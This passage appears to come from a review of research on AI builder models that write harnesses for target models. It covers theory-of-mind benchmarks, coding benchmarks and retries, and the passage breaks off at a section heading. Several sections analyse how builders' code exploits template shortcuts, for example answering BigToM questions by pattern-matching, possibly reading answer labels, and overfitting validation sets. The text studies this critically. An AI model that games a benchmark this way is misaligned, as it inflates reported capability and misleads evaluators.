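The seven harnesses that asked a model to verify answers averaged 67.9%, compared with 77.5% for the rest. This fits the problems with self-review seen in earlier experiments. In separate experiments, Qian, Liu and Ji let models overrule the answers of the human-designed harness, and accuracy fell for every model they tried. Many of the answers the models rejected had been correct.

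For 18 of the runs, records show whether code or the target answered each question. The share answered by code ranged from 10% to 100%, and harnesses with a larger share tended to score higher (the correlation is 0.72). This may be partly because GPT-5.5 wrote many of the best harnesses and also used a lot of code. But one harness by Codex 5.3 answered 58% of questions in code and scored 66.7%, while one by Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 46% in code and scored 87.0%. Whether the code's rules were right mattered more than the amount of code, and program length correlated only weakly with the score.

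### When code replaces the target

In the run where code answered all the questions and the target, GPT-5.4-mini, answered none, the harness written by Opus 4.7 scored 87.9%. By the usual definition, the target's uplift was 39 points. But the score would have been the same with any other model as the target, just as the robot skills ran equally well without a model. The best run used code for 86% of the questions, leaving about 550 for the target.

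A harness can raise the target model's score in two ways. It can help the target produce the answer, by giving it a clearer question, the relevant facts or a second attempt, or it can replace the target by working out the answer in code.

BigToM is the clearest case of replacement. *Understanding Social Reasoning in Language Models with Language Models* (Gandhi, Fränken and colleagues, 2023) introduced the test, which was built by having GPT-4 fill in 200 copies of a template. In one story, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. The template has one sentence in which the character notices the change and another in which they don't, with a matching answer for each. The question is what Noor believes is in the pitcher. The answer is almond milk if the story says she saw the swap, and oat milk otherwise. A program can answer by finding the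 sentence about noticing and matching the two options to the old and new states, without modelling belief.

Builders found such rules easily. At least 24 of the 57 harnesses answered all 1,200 BigToM questions correctly, including five of the six that GPT-5.4-mini wrote for itself. With the plain prompt, that model scored about 50%, which is also what it would score by always choosing the old state. The perfect scores are suspicious because Gandhi and colleagues estimate that about 3% of their generated items contain errors of common sense. A reader who relied on the story would probably answer a few of those items incorrectly, while a program that follows the template would get them all right.

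BigToM data can carry labels that mark which option came from the "prior" state and which from the "updated" one. Qian, Liu and Ji switched off shortcuts that used these labels, but Qian and colleagues do not describe such a step for the files they gave the builders. If those files contained the labels, some harnesses may have taken an even shorter route by reading them instead of the story.

Rules alone can also handle the other three tests, though with more work. Qian, Liu and Ji made a version of their harness that never calls a model, and adjusted its rules using the test questions but not the answers. It scored 91.3% on MMToM-QA, 93.7% on MuMA-ToM and 86.4% on Hi-ToM. The AI4AI run with the highest average scored 88.8%, 91.6% and 84.3% on the same tests. Adding a model made almost no difference on Hi-ToM, where the score stayed between 86.2% and 87.1% whether the model was the small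 Llama 3.1 8B or the much larger Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The same version scored only 6.75% on BigToM. The questions have two options, so choosing the opposite answer each time would have scored about 93%. The version's rules evidently captured the pattern but applied it backwards. The AI4AI results suggest that a model is not crucial on BigToM, although the version's designers conclude that it is.

Other theory-of-mind tests have the same weakness. *From Shortcuts to Reasoning* (2026) reports that two rules solve 87% of ExploreToM. One is to answer any question about a room with the only or most prominent room in the story, and the other is to answer questions about containers with the last container mentioned.

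Qian and colleagues do not regard this as cheating, because finding structure in a task from a few examples is part of what makes a good builder, and the rules of the experiment allowed it. Their view is reasonable for a company whose incoming work follows a template, since a program is cheaper and more consistent than a model. It gives weaker support to their description of the study as a transfer of capability to the target. On BigToM, much of what the builders demonstrated was their own programming skill, and a story that described the noticing in different words could make the program fail. The target could answer nearly all of these questions itself when given the longer prompt.

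### How much revising helped

Builders ran their harnesses on the 195 validation questions between 2 and 15 times, about five on average. The score rose by 21.6 points from the first validation run to the best one, so revising the harness within an attempt worked. Across attempts, though, the number of revisions had almost no relation to the final result (a correlation of 0.17). GPT-5.5's first attempt on Cursor used 15 validation runs and ended at 83.7%, while its second used 3 and reached 90.8%.

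Qian and colleagues conclude that the quality of a builder's ideas matters more than the amount of feedback. The correlation alone can't establish that, because builders incurred a penalty for each validation run, so most used a similar number, and a struggling builder has more reason to keep trying. Assigning the number of runs at random would test the conclusion better.

The best validation score, by contrast, predicted the final score very well (a correlation of 0.96). It overestimated the final score by 2.1 points on average, and by 4.8 for GPT-5.5, which suggests a little overfitting. The high correlation is less surprising given that the validation questions were a random sample of the same tests, and that final scores ranged from about 51% to 91%, so even a rough measure could rank them. The validation set had 30 MMToM-QA questions, so one answer moves that test's score by 3.3 points,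 and it would be hard to choose between two good harnesses using that score.

Repeated attempts with the same builder, product and target usually gave similar results, with a standard deviation of 3.6 points. The widest spread was from 66.9% to 87.0%, for Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code. The largest differences tended to come from harnesses that relied on code, where one mistake in a rule affects hundreds of questions. Such mistakes usually show up in validation, so Qian and colleagues suggest building two or three harnesses and keeping the one with the best validation score.

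### A stronger target and the room left to improve

Five of the builders also wrote harnesses for Gemini 3.5 Flash, which scored 76.1% with the plain prompt. Their harnesses raised it by 11.0 points, compared with 26.2 for GPT-5.4-mini. A target that starts higher has less room to gain, so it helps to divide each gain by the room left, or headroom:

$$g = \frac{S-B}{1-B}$$

GPT-5.4-mini gained 26.2 of a possible 51.2 points, or 51%. Gemini gained 11.0 of 23.9, or 46%. The two models gained similar shares of the possible points, but the results on individual tests are very different.

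| Test | GPT-5.4-mini, before and after | Share of room gained | Gemini 3.5 Flash, before and after | Share of room gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigToM | 50% → 89% | 78% | 49% → 92% | 82% |
| Hi-ToM | 57% → 73% | 37% | 82% → 77% | loss |
| MMToM-QA | 41% → 70% | 47% | 75% → 84% | 36% |
| MuMA-ToM | 47% → 71% | 45% | 98% → 96% | loss |

BigToM accounted for 96% of Gemini's gain. Gemini's average on the other three tests rose by less than a point. It also seems odd that Gemini, with a plain prompt, scored 98% on questions about several people's intentions but only 49% on BigToM, the simplest of the four tests. This suggests that the plain prompt was a poor measure of its ability on BigToM. Gemini scored below its own baseline in 9 of 20 combinations of builder and test, and every builder caused at least one such loss. GPT-5.4-mini never scored below its baseline. A harness can correct few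 errors in a model that is already right 98% of the time, and it risks making many correct answers wrong.

Education researchers call this ratio normalized gain and have long used it to compare classes that start from different levels. *A comparison of Hake's g and Cohen's d for analyzing gains* (2016) lists its faults, including a bias linked to low starting scores and the lack of a lower limit. Without a lower limit, a small loss can look severe. Gemini lost two points on MuMA-ToM, which equals its whole headroom, so its normalized gain is about −100%.

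Qian and colleagues go further and propose a "headroom law", in which the room left predicts the gain (a correlation of 0.75). They interpret it as a sign that harnesses recover abilities the target already has but uses unreliably. But the baseline $B$ is part of both quantities, and this pushes the correlation up. Hope, Friston and colleagues (2018), in *Recovery after stroke*, found the same problem in studies that compared patients' initial impairment with their recovery. *Arguments for the biological and predictive relevance of the proportional recovery rule* gives the formula for the correlation between baseline and change. Rewritten for headroom and gain, it is

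$$r=\frac{\sigma_B-\rho\,\sigma_S}{\sqrt{\sigma_S^2+\sigma_B^2-2\rho\,\sigma_S\sigma_B}}$$

where $\sigma_B$ and $\sigma_S$ are the spreads of the baseline and final scores and $\rho$ is the correlation between them. If the two scores were unrelated and equally spread, $r$ would still be 0.71.

Weaker models could gain more because the harness recovers ability they already have, or because its code does the task for them. If code answers every question, all targets finish with the same score, and the weakest gains the most whatever it could have done alone. Scores did converge, from 41–98% at baseline to 70–96% with the harnesses. Separating the two explanations would require running each harness without a target as well as with one.

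When a task needs a model throughout, the gain from a transferred harness still depends on headroom, but a stronger model's score does not necessarily fall. In *StarHarness*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 improve a harness for its own use on three sets of business tasks. ITBench asks for the cause of a fault in a computer system, EnterpriseOps-Gym covers requests to an IT department, and AutomationBench covers finance work across many applications. The researchers then used the finished harnesses, unchanged, with weaker and stronger models. The table gives each score before and after, with the share of headroom gained in brackets. The Qwen model is version 3.5 on ITBench and 3.6 on the others.

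| Target | ITBench | EnterpriseOps-Gym | AutomationBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 27B | 25.6 → 70.0 (60%) | 18.2 → 38.8 (25%) | 48.2 → 75.5 (53%) |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 33.1 → 79.4 (69%) | 13.6 → 31.1 (20%) | 29.6 → 70.0 (57%) |
| GPT-5.4 | 40.0 → 75.0 (58%) | 23.3 → 43.7 (27%) | 57.1 → 83.2 (61%) |
| GPT-5.5 | 50.8 → 78.7 (57%) | 37.8 → 48.5 (17%) | 59.6 → 84.9 (63%) |

GPT-5.5 gained the fewest points on all three benchmarks. As a share of the points still available, its gains were close to the other models', and the type of task mattered more than the target model. These scores include tasks used in the search. On tasks kept out of the search, GPT-5.4 still gained 31.7, 15.1 and 29.3 points.

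Some of the changes took work away from the model. On ITBench, a new tool ranked the likely causes of a fault from the evidence, and the small GPT-5.4-mini then did as well as GPT-5.5. Other changes mainly made the tools easier to use, for example by removing empty fields that the server would reject. On EnterpriseOps-Gym, the stronger models kept their lead, and GPT-5.4-mini with the harness still scored lower than GPT-5.5 without it.

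There is also evidence that a strong agent needs little support beyond a coding environment. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) compared types of support for agents that do machine-learning engineering. A coding environment helped the most, and adding further support brought no statistically significant improvement as the agent became more autonomous.

### What the built harnesses still get wrong

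Qian and colleagues found that the eight best harnesses for GPT-5.4-mini corrected, on average, 83% of the model's wrong answers and made 7% of its correct answers wrong. In the best run, the harness corrected 1,717 answers and made 105 wrong.

The remaining errors clustered in the harder types of question. On Hi-ToM, the harnesses were right 99.9% of the time about where an object really was, 81.4% of the time about what one character believed, and 70.0% of the time about the most deeply nested beliefs. They did worse on stories with deception (77.2%) than on those without (82.9%). On MMToM-QA, accuracy fell to 68.0% for one type of question about a person's goals. On MuMA-ToM, the harnesses correctly answered 98.5% of plain belief questions and 87.2% of questions about whether someone meant to help or hinder.

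Different harnesses corrected different errors. Together, the top harnesses fixed 97% of the target's original mistakes, so Qian and colleagues suggest combining them. A combined system would need a way to choose between harnesses when their answers differ, and it would fix 97% only if it always chose correctly. On the three tests with only two or three options per question, several harnesses that make different guesses will also fix many errors between them by luck.

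All of this evidence comes from tests on short stories with a fixed list of answers, and most of the questions follow a regular form. Qian and colleagues chose these tests partly because they combine such regularities with harder reasoning. The researchers call for trials on more open-ended work and propose making the set-up a standard test of builders, which could measure both accuracy and how much of the target's work a harness takes over.

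## Does a better builder make a better harness?

In the experiment by Qian and colleagues, the choice of builder and its reasoning effort greatly affected the finished harness. Lin and colleagues compared seven builders on other tasks and found hardly any difference between a model with nine billion weights and Claude Opus 4.6. Most of the conflict seems to come from the very different jobs the two teams gave their builders.

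### Writing an update and using it

A target's score can rise after an update because the builder wrote a good one, or because the target is good at using what it gets. Lin and colleagues call these two abilities harness-updating and harness-benefit. To tell them apart, they hold the targets fixed while they change the builder, and then do the reverse. Each pair of target $f$ and builder $e$ begins with the same harness $H_0$ and works through the same stream of tasks, and the builder revises the harness after every batch. The gain of the pair is

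$$\Delta(f,e)=J\big(f,H_T^{(f,e)}\big)-J(f,H_0)$$

where $J$ is the pass rate and $H_T^{(f,e)}$ is the harness that the pair has after $T$ rounds. A builder's harness-updating score is its mean gain over a fixed set of targets $\mathcal{F}^*$, and a target's harness-benefit is its largest gain over a fixed set of builders $\mathcal{E}^*$:

$$\Delta_{\text{update}}(e)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{F}^*|}\sum_{f\in\mathcal{F}^*}\Delta(f,e)\qquad\qquad \Delta_{\text{benefit}}(f)=\max_{e\in\mathcal{E}^*}\Delta(f,e)$$

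Both sets contain the same three models. The table gives the figures for SWE-bench Verified, with gains in percentage points and each target's starting pass rate in brackets.

| Builder | Target: Opus 4.6 (74.2%) | Target: Sonnet 4.6 (73.2%) | Target: Qwen3-235B (20.7%) | Harness-updating (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 2.2 | 2.8 | 17.3 | 7.4 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 2.6 | 2.4 | 17.1 | 7.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | 2.4 | 2.8 | 19.3 | 8.2 |
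| **Harness-benefit (maximum)** | 2.6 | 2.8 | 19.3 | |

The gains change a lot from column to column and very little from row to row.

Taking a maximum biases harness-benefit upward. Even if three builders are equally good, their measured gains differ by chance, and the formula uses the largest. With normally distributed noise, the largest of three results exceeds their true mean by about 0.85 standard deviations on average. If a pass rate had a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs, the bias would be about 1.3 points. That is half of Opus 4.6's gain, but it would hardly matter for Qwen3-235B.

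Lin and colleagues also depart from the formula by scoring each task with the harness as it stood when the target reached that task, before the builder saw the result. This keeps a task from influencing its own score. But the early tasks count in full even though the harness had barely changed by then, which probably makes both the gains and the differences between builders look smaller.

### Seven builders, at most 3.1 points apart

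The other two benchmarks were MCP-Atlas, with 500 requests that each need several calls to outside tools, and SkillsBench, with 86 tasks from 11 fields. Across the seven builders, harness-updating ranged from 5.9 to 8.2 points on SWE-bench Verified, from 0.6 to 3.6 on MCP-Atlas and from 0.7 to 3.8 on SkillsBench. Qwen3-235B came first on SWE-bench Verified and last on MCP-Atlas. The smallest builder, Qwen3.5-9B, came first on SkillsBench.

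One SkillsBench task suggests that a small model can keep up with a stronger one at writing skills because the stronger model has little to add once a short text contains the right steps. The target, Opus 4.6, had to write a program that counts job submissions in a stream of events. With no skill, it left out a step that filters for finished jobs and scored 0.67. Qwen3.5-9B and Opus each wrote a skill from earlier runs, and the two skills listed the same five steps with small differences in how to code them. With either skill, the target scored 1.0.

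However, the ranking of the builders on SkillsBench means very little, because the gap of 3.1 points amounts to 8 successes in 258 results (86 tasks for each of three targets). Qwen3.5-9B owed most of its lead to one target, Sonnet 4.6, which solved 27 tasks with its skills instead of 21. It also gave Opus the worst result of all seven builders. It is safer to conclude that no builder was far ahead than that Qwen3.5-9B was the best.

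Lin and colleagues advise spending on the target instead of the builder. Their strongest target with its worst builder still beat their weakest target with its best builder by 18.6 to 35.2 points. This mostly shows that Opus is a better model than Qwen3-235B. It doesn't help developers choose a builder if they have to use a cheap target.

### Why the weakest targets gained little

The next table shows all six targets. The first two columns of figures are for SWE-bench Verified, and the last two come from a separate analysis of SkillsBench runs.

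| Target | Pass rate at start | Harness-benefit | Runs that loaded a skill | Of those, runs that followed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 3.6% | 4.4 | 25% | 14% |
| Qwen3-235B | 20.7% | 19.3 | 96% | 35% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 26.2% | 15.8 | 45% | 44% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 66.0% | 2.4 | 79% | 60% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.2% | 2.8 | 96% | 73% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 74.2% | 2.6 | 96% | 76% |

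Opus had less room to improve, which may explain its small gain, but Qwen3-32B had the most room and still gained little. The pattern is the same when each gain is measured as a share of the room to improve, at 5% for Qwen3-32B, 24% for Qwen3-235B and 10% for Opus.

A stored skill has no effect unless the target loads it, and Qwen3-32B usually didn't. In one run it picked the right skill but put the request to load it in a message that also contained its reasoning and a plan. The harness accepted only one action per message and rejected the whole message, so the target continued without the skill.

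Targets also did not always follow the skills they loaded. One skill, for turning essays into an audiobook, listed several text-to-speech methods to try in turn. Qwen3-32B tried the first, got an error about a missing file, never tried the others, and declared the task complete on turn 10 with no valid output. Claude Sonnet 4.6, acting as judge, scored from 0 to 1 how closely the targets followed their skills at different points in a run. Qwen3-32B's score fell from 0.52 just after loading to 0.13 at the end, while Opus's fell from 0.89 to 0.80. Sonnet saw the runs without model names, but it was also one of the models under test.

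These two failures explain Qwen3-32B's poor result well, but they predict less well which model gains most. Qwen3-235B loaded skills as often as Opus and followed them half as often, yet it had the largest gain on SWE-bench Verified. On SkillsBench, where the researchers measured the failures, it gained only 1.1 points, while Haiku 4.5 gained 15.1. On MCP-Atlas, GPT-OSS-120B had the largest gain, 7.0 points. The mid-range peak in gains is clearest on SWE-bench Verified.

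### VeRO: rewriting a whole agent

Skills are a small part of a harness. In *VeRO*, Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues (2026) let builders change the entire program around GPT-4.1 mini, including its tools and control flow. Each builder could request eight evaluations. Software around the builder saved every edit as a separate version, stored the traces, and blocked access to the held-out tasks. The researchers at Scale AI compared seven set-ups on five kinds of task and ran each combination three times, for a total of 105 runs. Another 15 runs tested GEPA, an existing method for improving prompts.

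The average score rose from 50% to 61% in the best set-up. Nearly all of the gain came from three kinds of task that depend on tools: multi-step research questions, simulated customer service, and short factual questions. Scores on mathematics and graduate-level science hardly moved, and a budget of 32 evaluations did no better there than a budget of 2.

In the same set-up, harnesses built by Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 59%, those by Claude Sonnet 4.5 57%, and those by GPT-5.2-Codex 52%. The ranking varied by task. GPT-5.2-Codex did best on the science questions, and Sonnet's best customer-service run reached 72%, compared with 57% for Opus's. With three runs per task, the gap between the two Claude models is too small to show which is better. The builder's own harness mattered about as much as the model. Sonnet's harnesses averaged 53% when it worked in plain Claude Code and 61% when it worked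 in an agent with sub-agents, tools for reading traces, and a library of design patterns. In Qian and colleagues' experiment, moving builders between coding products made almost no difference, but all of those products were mature.

Builders made little use of their freedom. A model sorted every change by type, and after the early part of a run, more than half of the attempts edited the prompt. Ursekar and colleagues think that builders go back to prompts when a bolder change fails. This is a poor fallback, since Sonnet averaged only 54% when it was limited to prompts, tool descriptions and settings, and GEPA, which edits the same parts, also averaged 54%. They add that on tool tasks the best version usually appeared before the halfway point.

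The changes also depended on luck. In a trial on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2, the builder ran three times and twice found a bug in the target's harness that had caused 11 of its 41 crashes. In the other run, the builder missed the bug and shortened the target's context instead. The target's score after that run was the highest of the three, at 33 tasks solved, up from 27 at the start.

### Evo-Bench: one target, nine builders

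*Evo-Bench* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) is designed to isolate the effect of the builder. The target model is always DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and it starts with a harness that can only run shell commands and submit an answer. The builder has 48 hours and up to 20 rounds to rewrite the harness's code, using 160 validation tasks. The researchers then freeze the last version and score it on 448 new tasks in web research, office work and general assistance.

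All nine builders improved the harness, raising its score from 29.7 points to between 35.9 (Gemma-4-31B) and 46.3 (GPT-5.6 Sol). Claude Opus 4.8 was close behind with 45.8. A combination of harnesses that people had designed for each field scored 47.5. Here too, larger models did not always build better harnesses, as the open model Qwen3.6-27B finished ahead of DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.7 Code.

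Most of the improvement came from web research, where the starting harness had no search tool. Weighted as in the overall score, web research accounted for about 13 of GPT-5.6 Sol's 16.6-point gain. Office work scores rose by at most 3.3 points. On general tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol's harness scored 59.4 and the human-designed harness 56.3, a lead of two tasks out of 64.

The researchers also chose tasks in a way that may favour some builders. They had four models evolve harnesses on separate tasks, picked 12 of the results, and kept the benchmark tasks on which better harnesses scored higher. This removes tasks that no harness can affect, so the benchmark distinguishes builders better than an ordinary one would. But tasks that respond to these models' kind of improvement had a better chance of selection, and three of the four, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2, then took the top three places.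 Each builder had only one run, so small differences in the ranking are unreliable.

### HarnessDev: starting from almost nothing

In *HarnessDev* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the builder starts with a seed that can parse replies and log events but has no working loop and scores zero on every benchmark. The builder has to turn this seed into a complete harness, then improve it over ten rounds. The 2,207 tasks cover coding, writing, data analysis and web research.

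When each builder was also the target, Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest, at 67.8, and Seed 2.0 Pro lowest, at 22.8. The human-made reference harnesses scored 86.2, a figure that seems to exclude the machine-learning benchmark because it equals the mean of the other four reference scores. Opus beat the reference on machine learning, winning medals in 32.9% of competitions against 24.0%, and was slightly ahead on writing. It was far behind on web research, at 52.4% against 92.2%.

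The scores changed a great deal when Gemini 3.1 Pro ran all the harnesses. Opus's harness fell from 69.3% to 33.0% on the coding benchmark SWE-Pro, while Qwen 3.7 Max's harness rose from 32.3% to 49.9% on web research. Builders may tune harnesses to themselves, or Gemini may simply be a weaker programmer than Opus and a better web researcher than Qwen. The researchers would also need Gemini's scores in the human-made harnesses to tell which. *Doc2Harness* (2026) objects more generally that a task score always includes the ability of the model inside the harness, and starts instead from the idea that a harness's functions can be listed one by one. Such a list could show that a part exists, but not whether it helps.

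Builders also differ in the improvement stage. The table gives each builder's overall score from the first stage, then its gains in points.

| Builder | First-stage score | Gain on visible tasks | Gain on held-out tasks, own model | Gain on held-out tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 67.8 | 3.0 | 4.4 | 2.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 55.1 | 5.9 | 3.8 | −10.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 45.2 | 13.4 | 3.2 | −2.4 |
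| Qwen 3.7 Max | 44.0 | 13.9 | 1.4 | −1.1 |

The builders' ranking on held-out tasks is the reverse of their ranking on visible ones. Qwen and DeepSeek improved most on the visible tasks but lost most of that gain on new ones, whereas Opus's smaller gain held up, even when another model ran the harness. If that pattern is real, strong builders are strong partly because their changes generalise, but four builders is a small sample. Even good builders were poor at picking their own best work, since only two of the nine versions that builders declared final matched their best held-out score.

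Of these builders' 64 version changes, 58 altered the control flow and 37 altered tools. They didn't favour prompts, perhaps because they started from their own code instead of someone else's agent, or because they were newer models than those in VeRO.

### What accounts for the disagreement

The gap between the best and the worst builder varies by a factor of ten across studies. HarnessDev is missing from the table because its overall scores do not separate the effect of the builder from that of the target.

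| Study | What the builder could change | Target | Best builder minus worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | Skills, plus prompts and notes on MCP-Atlas | Three models, two of them strong | 2.3 to 3.1 points |
| Ursekar and colleagues | The whole agent program | GPT-4.1 mini | 7 points |
| Huang, Yang and colleagues | The whole harness | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 10.4 points |
| Qian and colleagues | Anything, including programs that answer the question | GPT-5.4-mini | 31.2 points |

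The largest factor seems to be which parts of the harness the builder may edit. When Qwen3-32B put its request to load a skill in the wrong format, a builder with access to the code could have made the harness accept it. Lin and colleagues' builders could only write another skill, which the target would also have failed to load. *HarnessX* (2026) instead allows code to be attached at eight points in a run, including one where it can change a tool's input and one where it can change the tool's result. This code runs without the target having to load it, which would also explain why the weakest target gains the most in some studies. In Evo-Bench, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B had the lowest starting score, 13.9, and gained 14.0 and 15.3 points with two builders, more than either stronger target gained with the same builders. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026)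 also notes that Meta-Harness and HarnessX helped weaker targets more than strong ones.

The same effect may also appear in Lin and colleagues' results. MCP-Atlas was the only benchmark where builders could edit more than skills, and gains there matched builder ability somewhat better: 3.6 points for Opus, 2.6 for Sonnet, 2.3 for Haiku and 1.0 for Qwen3.5-9B. Qwen3-235B doesn't fit the pattern, because it came last. A proper test would give the same builders both skills-only and broader access to the same targets. Ursekar and colleagues came close by comparing restricted and unrestricted editing, but they used only one builder model.

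The time allowed for revision explains less. In Qian and colleagues' experiment, the gap was already there in the first validation run, when harnesses by Claude Opus 4.7 at its highest effort averaged 67% and those by Grok 0.1 averaged 34%. Huang, Yang and colleagues found that two builders did consistently better with 48 hours than with 24, although most builders stopped before using up their rounds. In Qian and colleagues' experiment, Opus's first drafts scored about the same at low effort (61%) as at high effort (62%), but revision raised the low-effort harnesses by only 8 points and the high-effort ones by 23, so extra reasoning seems to help a builder learn from its failures. Extra reasoning had less feedback to use in Lin and colleagues' loop, because the target attempted each task only once and the builder couldn't test a draft on the same tasks before moving on.

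How much builders differ also depends on whether code can solve the task. Qian and colleagues' builders barely differed on BigToM, the test with the simplest shortcut, because nearly all of them found the rule. Without BigToM, the gap between the best and worst builder is still 29 points. The gap was widest on MuMA-ToM, where scores ranged from 47% to 88% and most harnesses left the answering to the target. A test without an obvious shortcut leaves builders more room to differ. But builders differ little where neither code nor tools can help, as with VeRO's mathematics and science questions.

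Differences between builders are also harder to see when the target is strong. Two of Lin and colleagues' three targets already passed nearly three quarters of the SWE-bench tasks, and no builder changed either one's score by more than 3.6 points. *Task-CoEvolve* (2026) reports no improvement from a search around DeepSeek-V4-Flash on Terminal-Bench 2.1, where the starting harness and the best of ten candidates both solved 70.8% of tasks. Its explanation is that a strong model needs less support. But ten candidates is a short search, and 26 of the 89 tasks were still unsolved.

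A cheap builder is probably good enough, then, to produce a few written skills for a strong model. A builder that has to write the whole program around a weak model is worth paying more for, up to a point. In Evo-Bench, DeepSeek V4 Pro gained 9.4 points for less than a dollar in model use, GLM-5.2 gained 13.8 for under $40, and GPT-5.6 Sol gained 16.6 for more than $500. The last 2.8 points cost more than ten times as much as the first 13.8, which makes sense only if the harness will run on a great many tasks.

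## Do the gains survive fair comparison and new tasks?

Most of the gains described so far were measured by comparing a finished harness with the one the search started from, which ignores the computation used in the search. A builder that tests ten harnesses on the same tasks gives the target ten tries at each task, and some of the improvement may come from the extra tries. A finished harness can also use more tokens per task than the original, for example by answering several times and taking a vote. Using more computation on each task is called test-time scaling, and it needs no builder. A fair test therefore gives the original harness the same amount of computation and checks whether the built one still does better.

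### What plain retries can do

Suppose a target solves a task in 40% of its tries, and the harness lets it try five times. If a reliable test suite picks out a correct answer whenever there is one, the task fails only when all five tries fail:

$$1-(1-p)^N = 1-0.6^5 \approx 92\%$$

Now replace the test suite with a model that reviews each answer. It approves 80% of the correct answers and 60% of the wrong ones, and the harness returns one of the approved answers at random. Ignoring the rare case in which it approves none, the chance of success is

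$$\frac{0.4\times 0.8}{0.4\times 0.8+0.6\times 0.6}=\frac{0.32}{0.68}\approx 47\%$$

The same five tries add 52 points with a perfect selector and 7 with a poor one. More tries would hardly help the poor selector, because the number of tries doesn't appear in its formula.

Real benchmarks mix easy and hard tasks, so retries help less than this. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 69.9% of tasks in one try. If it had a 70% chance of solving each task on every try, five tries with a perfect selector would solve 99.8%. The actual figure was 84.8%, because Opus failed some tasks every time. When Opus had to choose among its own five answers, it scored 74.7%, which captured about a third of the possible gain.

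### Retries against harness search on terminal tasks

*Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares four ways of using the same budget of five rounds. The target can make five independent tries, or revise its previous try each time. Alternatively, a builder can revise either one harness for all tasks or a separate harness for each task between rounds. All four methods start with the same harness, which has only a shell tool, and the builder is the same model as the target. The table averages results for three models (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini) on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1.

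| Method | Score without test results | Solved in at least one of five rounds, with test results |
|---|---|---|
| One try, starting harness | 68.2% | – |
| Five independent tries | 72.3% | 82.0% |
| Five tries, each revising the last | 69.3% | 87.1% |
| One harness revised for all tasks | 67.4% | 79.0% |
| A harness revised for each task | 71.8% | 85.6% |

Neither form of harness search beat the best plain retries. Without test results, revising a shared harness lowered GPT-5.4's score from 75.3% to 69.7%. With test results, a single run of the finished shared harness solved 69.7% of tasks on average, compared with 67.6% for the starting one. Some of the gaps are small, and with a doubled budget for Opus, the harness revised for each task did slightly better than retries. Overall, the results suggest no clear advantage for harness search.

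The comparison is a little unfair to the shared harness, because retries cost five times as much on every future task and a finished harness does not. The harness's value depends on whether it works on tasks the builder has not seen, so Wang, Zhu and colleagues split the benchmark into 45 tasks for the search, 10 for choosing the best version and 34 for the final test. The average score on those 34 was 63.2% both before and after the search. Each task is worth about three points, so the test could have missed a modest gain. The researchers had also switched off the part of their method, Agentic Harness Engineering, that looks up harnesses tuned for the benchmark, so the result doesn't cover the complete system.

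The edits were sensible, and many were familiar, such as preventing the target from exiting before its work was verified. But when the builder revised a harness for one task, it mostly recorded facts about that task, such as which version of a program to install. A capable target can often rediscover such facts within one run, so recording them saves time but rarely makes an unsolved task solvable.

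### Where harness search won

The same researchers found clear gains in long games. ARC-AGI-3 consists of visual games without instructions, so the agent must work out the rules and the goal by playing. A level's score is the human's number of actions divided by the agent's, squared and capped, so an agent that needs twice as many actions as a human earns a quarter of the points. Each agent had up to 2,000 actions per game and started from a strong harness with its note-keeping switched off. The table gives the average over the 25 public games.

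| What the agent could change during a game | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|
| Only its strategy | 43.3 | 21.1 |
| Notes | 59.3 | 25.9 |
| Notes, skills, tools and automatic triggers | 77.5 | 38.2 |

The last row is about 80% higher than the first for both models. In one game, GPT-5.6 Terra misread the symbols on the screen. With only notes to help, it took 1,415 actions and did not pass the second of six levels. When it could write tools, it wrote one to compare the symbols pixel by pixel and finished the game in 256 actions.

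Wang, Zhu and colleagues tested harness revision on five games and simulators from EdgeBench, a set of long tasks with detailed feedback. Each agent had 12 hours and started from its model maker's own harness, Claude Code or Codex. Revising the harness raised the average best score from 48.3 to 54.7 with Opus and from 45.9 to 49.8 with GPT-5.4, an average gain of 11%. However, the revised harness scored lower in three of the ten individual comparisons.

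According to Wang, Zhu and colleagues, the games leave more room to improve than terminal tasks, have unfamiliar rules, and give detailed feedback throughout. On terminal tasks, a shell and a short prompt are nearly enough, and the remaining failures depend more on the model's reasoning. A game also lasts long enough to make building a tool worth the effort. Opus wrote about 11 tools per game and ran them 132 times.

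Two features of the experiment limit what we can conclude from the 80%. The budget counts actions in the game but not calls that only inspect the screen, so the agents may have used different amounts of computation. Each harness was also for a single game. The result shows that an agent can adapt well during a long task, but the researchers did not test whether the tools help in another game.

Kim and colleagues found a similar contrast by giving each system up to 128 tries per task. On LawBench, which asks for the criminal charges in a case, a harness built by Meta-Harness put GPT-OSS-20B 16 points ahead of the larger GPT-OSS-120B when each had one try. The larger model led from 11 tries on, and after 64 tries it had solved 60% of the cases at least once, compared with 56% for the smaller model with its harness. The harness had added 25 points to the smaller model's one-try score, but 21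 of those points came from cases that the model could already solve on some tries.

By contrast, one question in the web-style research test asked who produced the film *Blow Out*. With the original harness, Qwen3-8B never reached the page with the answer in 128 tries. Retrying could not help, because the harness repeated the question as its second search and never fetched the information needed. The built harness searched for the right name instead, and the model answered correctly 122 times. But on the hardest questions in that test, all 40 harnesses from one harness search stayed below the larger Qwen3-32B with the original harness, whatever the number of tries.

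### How much of a gain is overfitting

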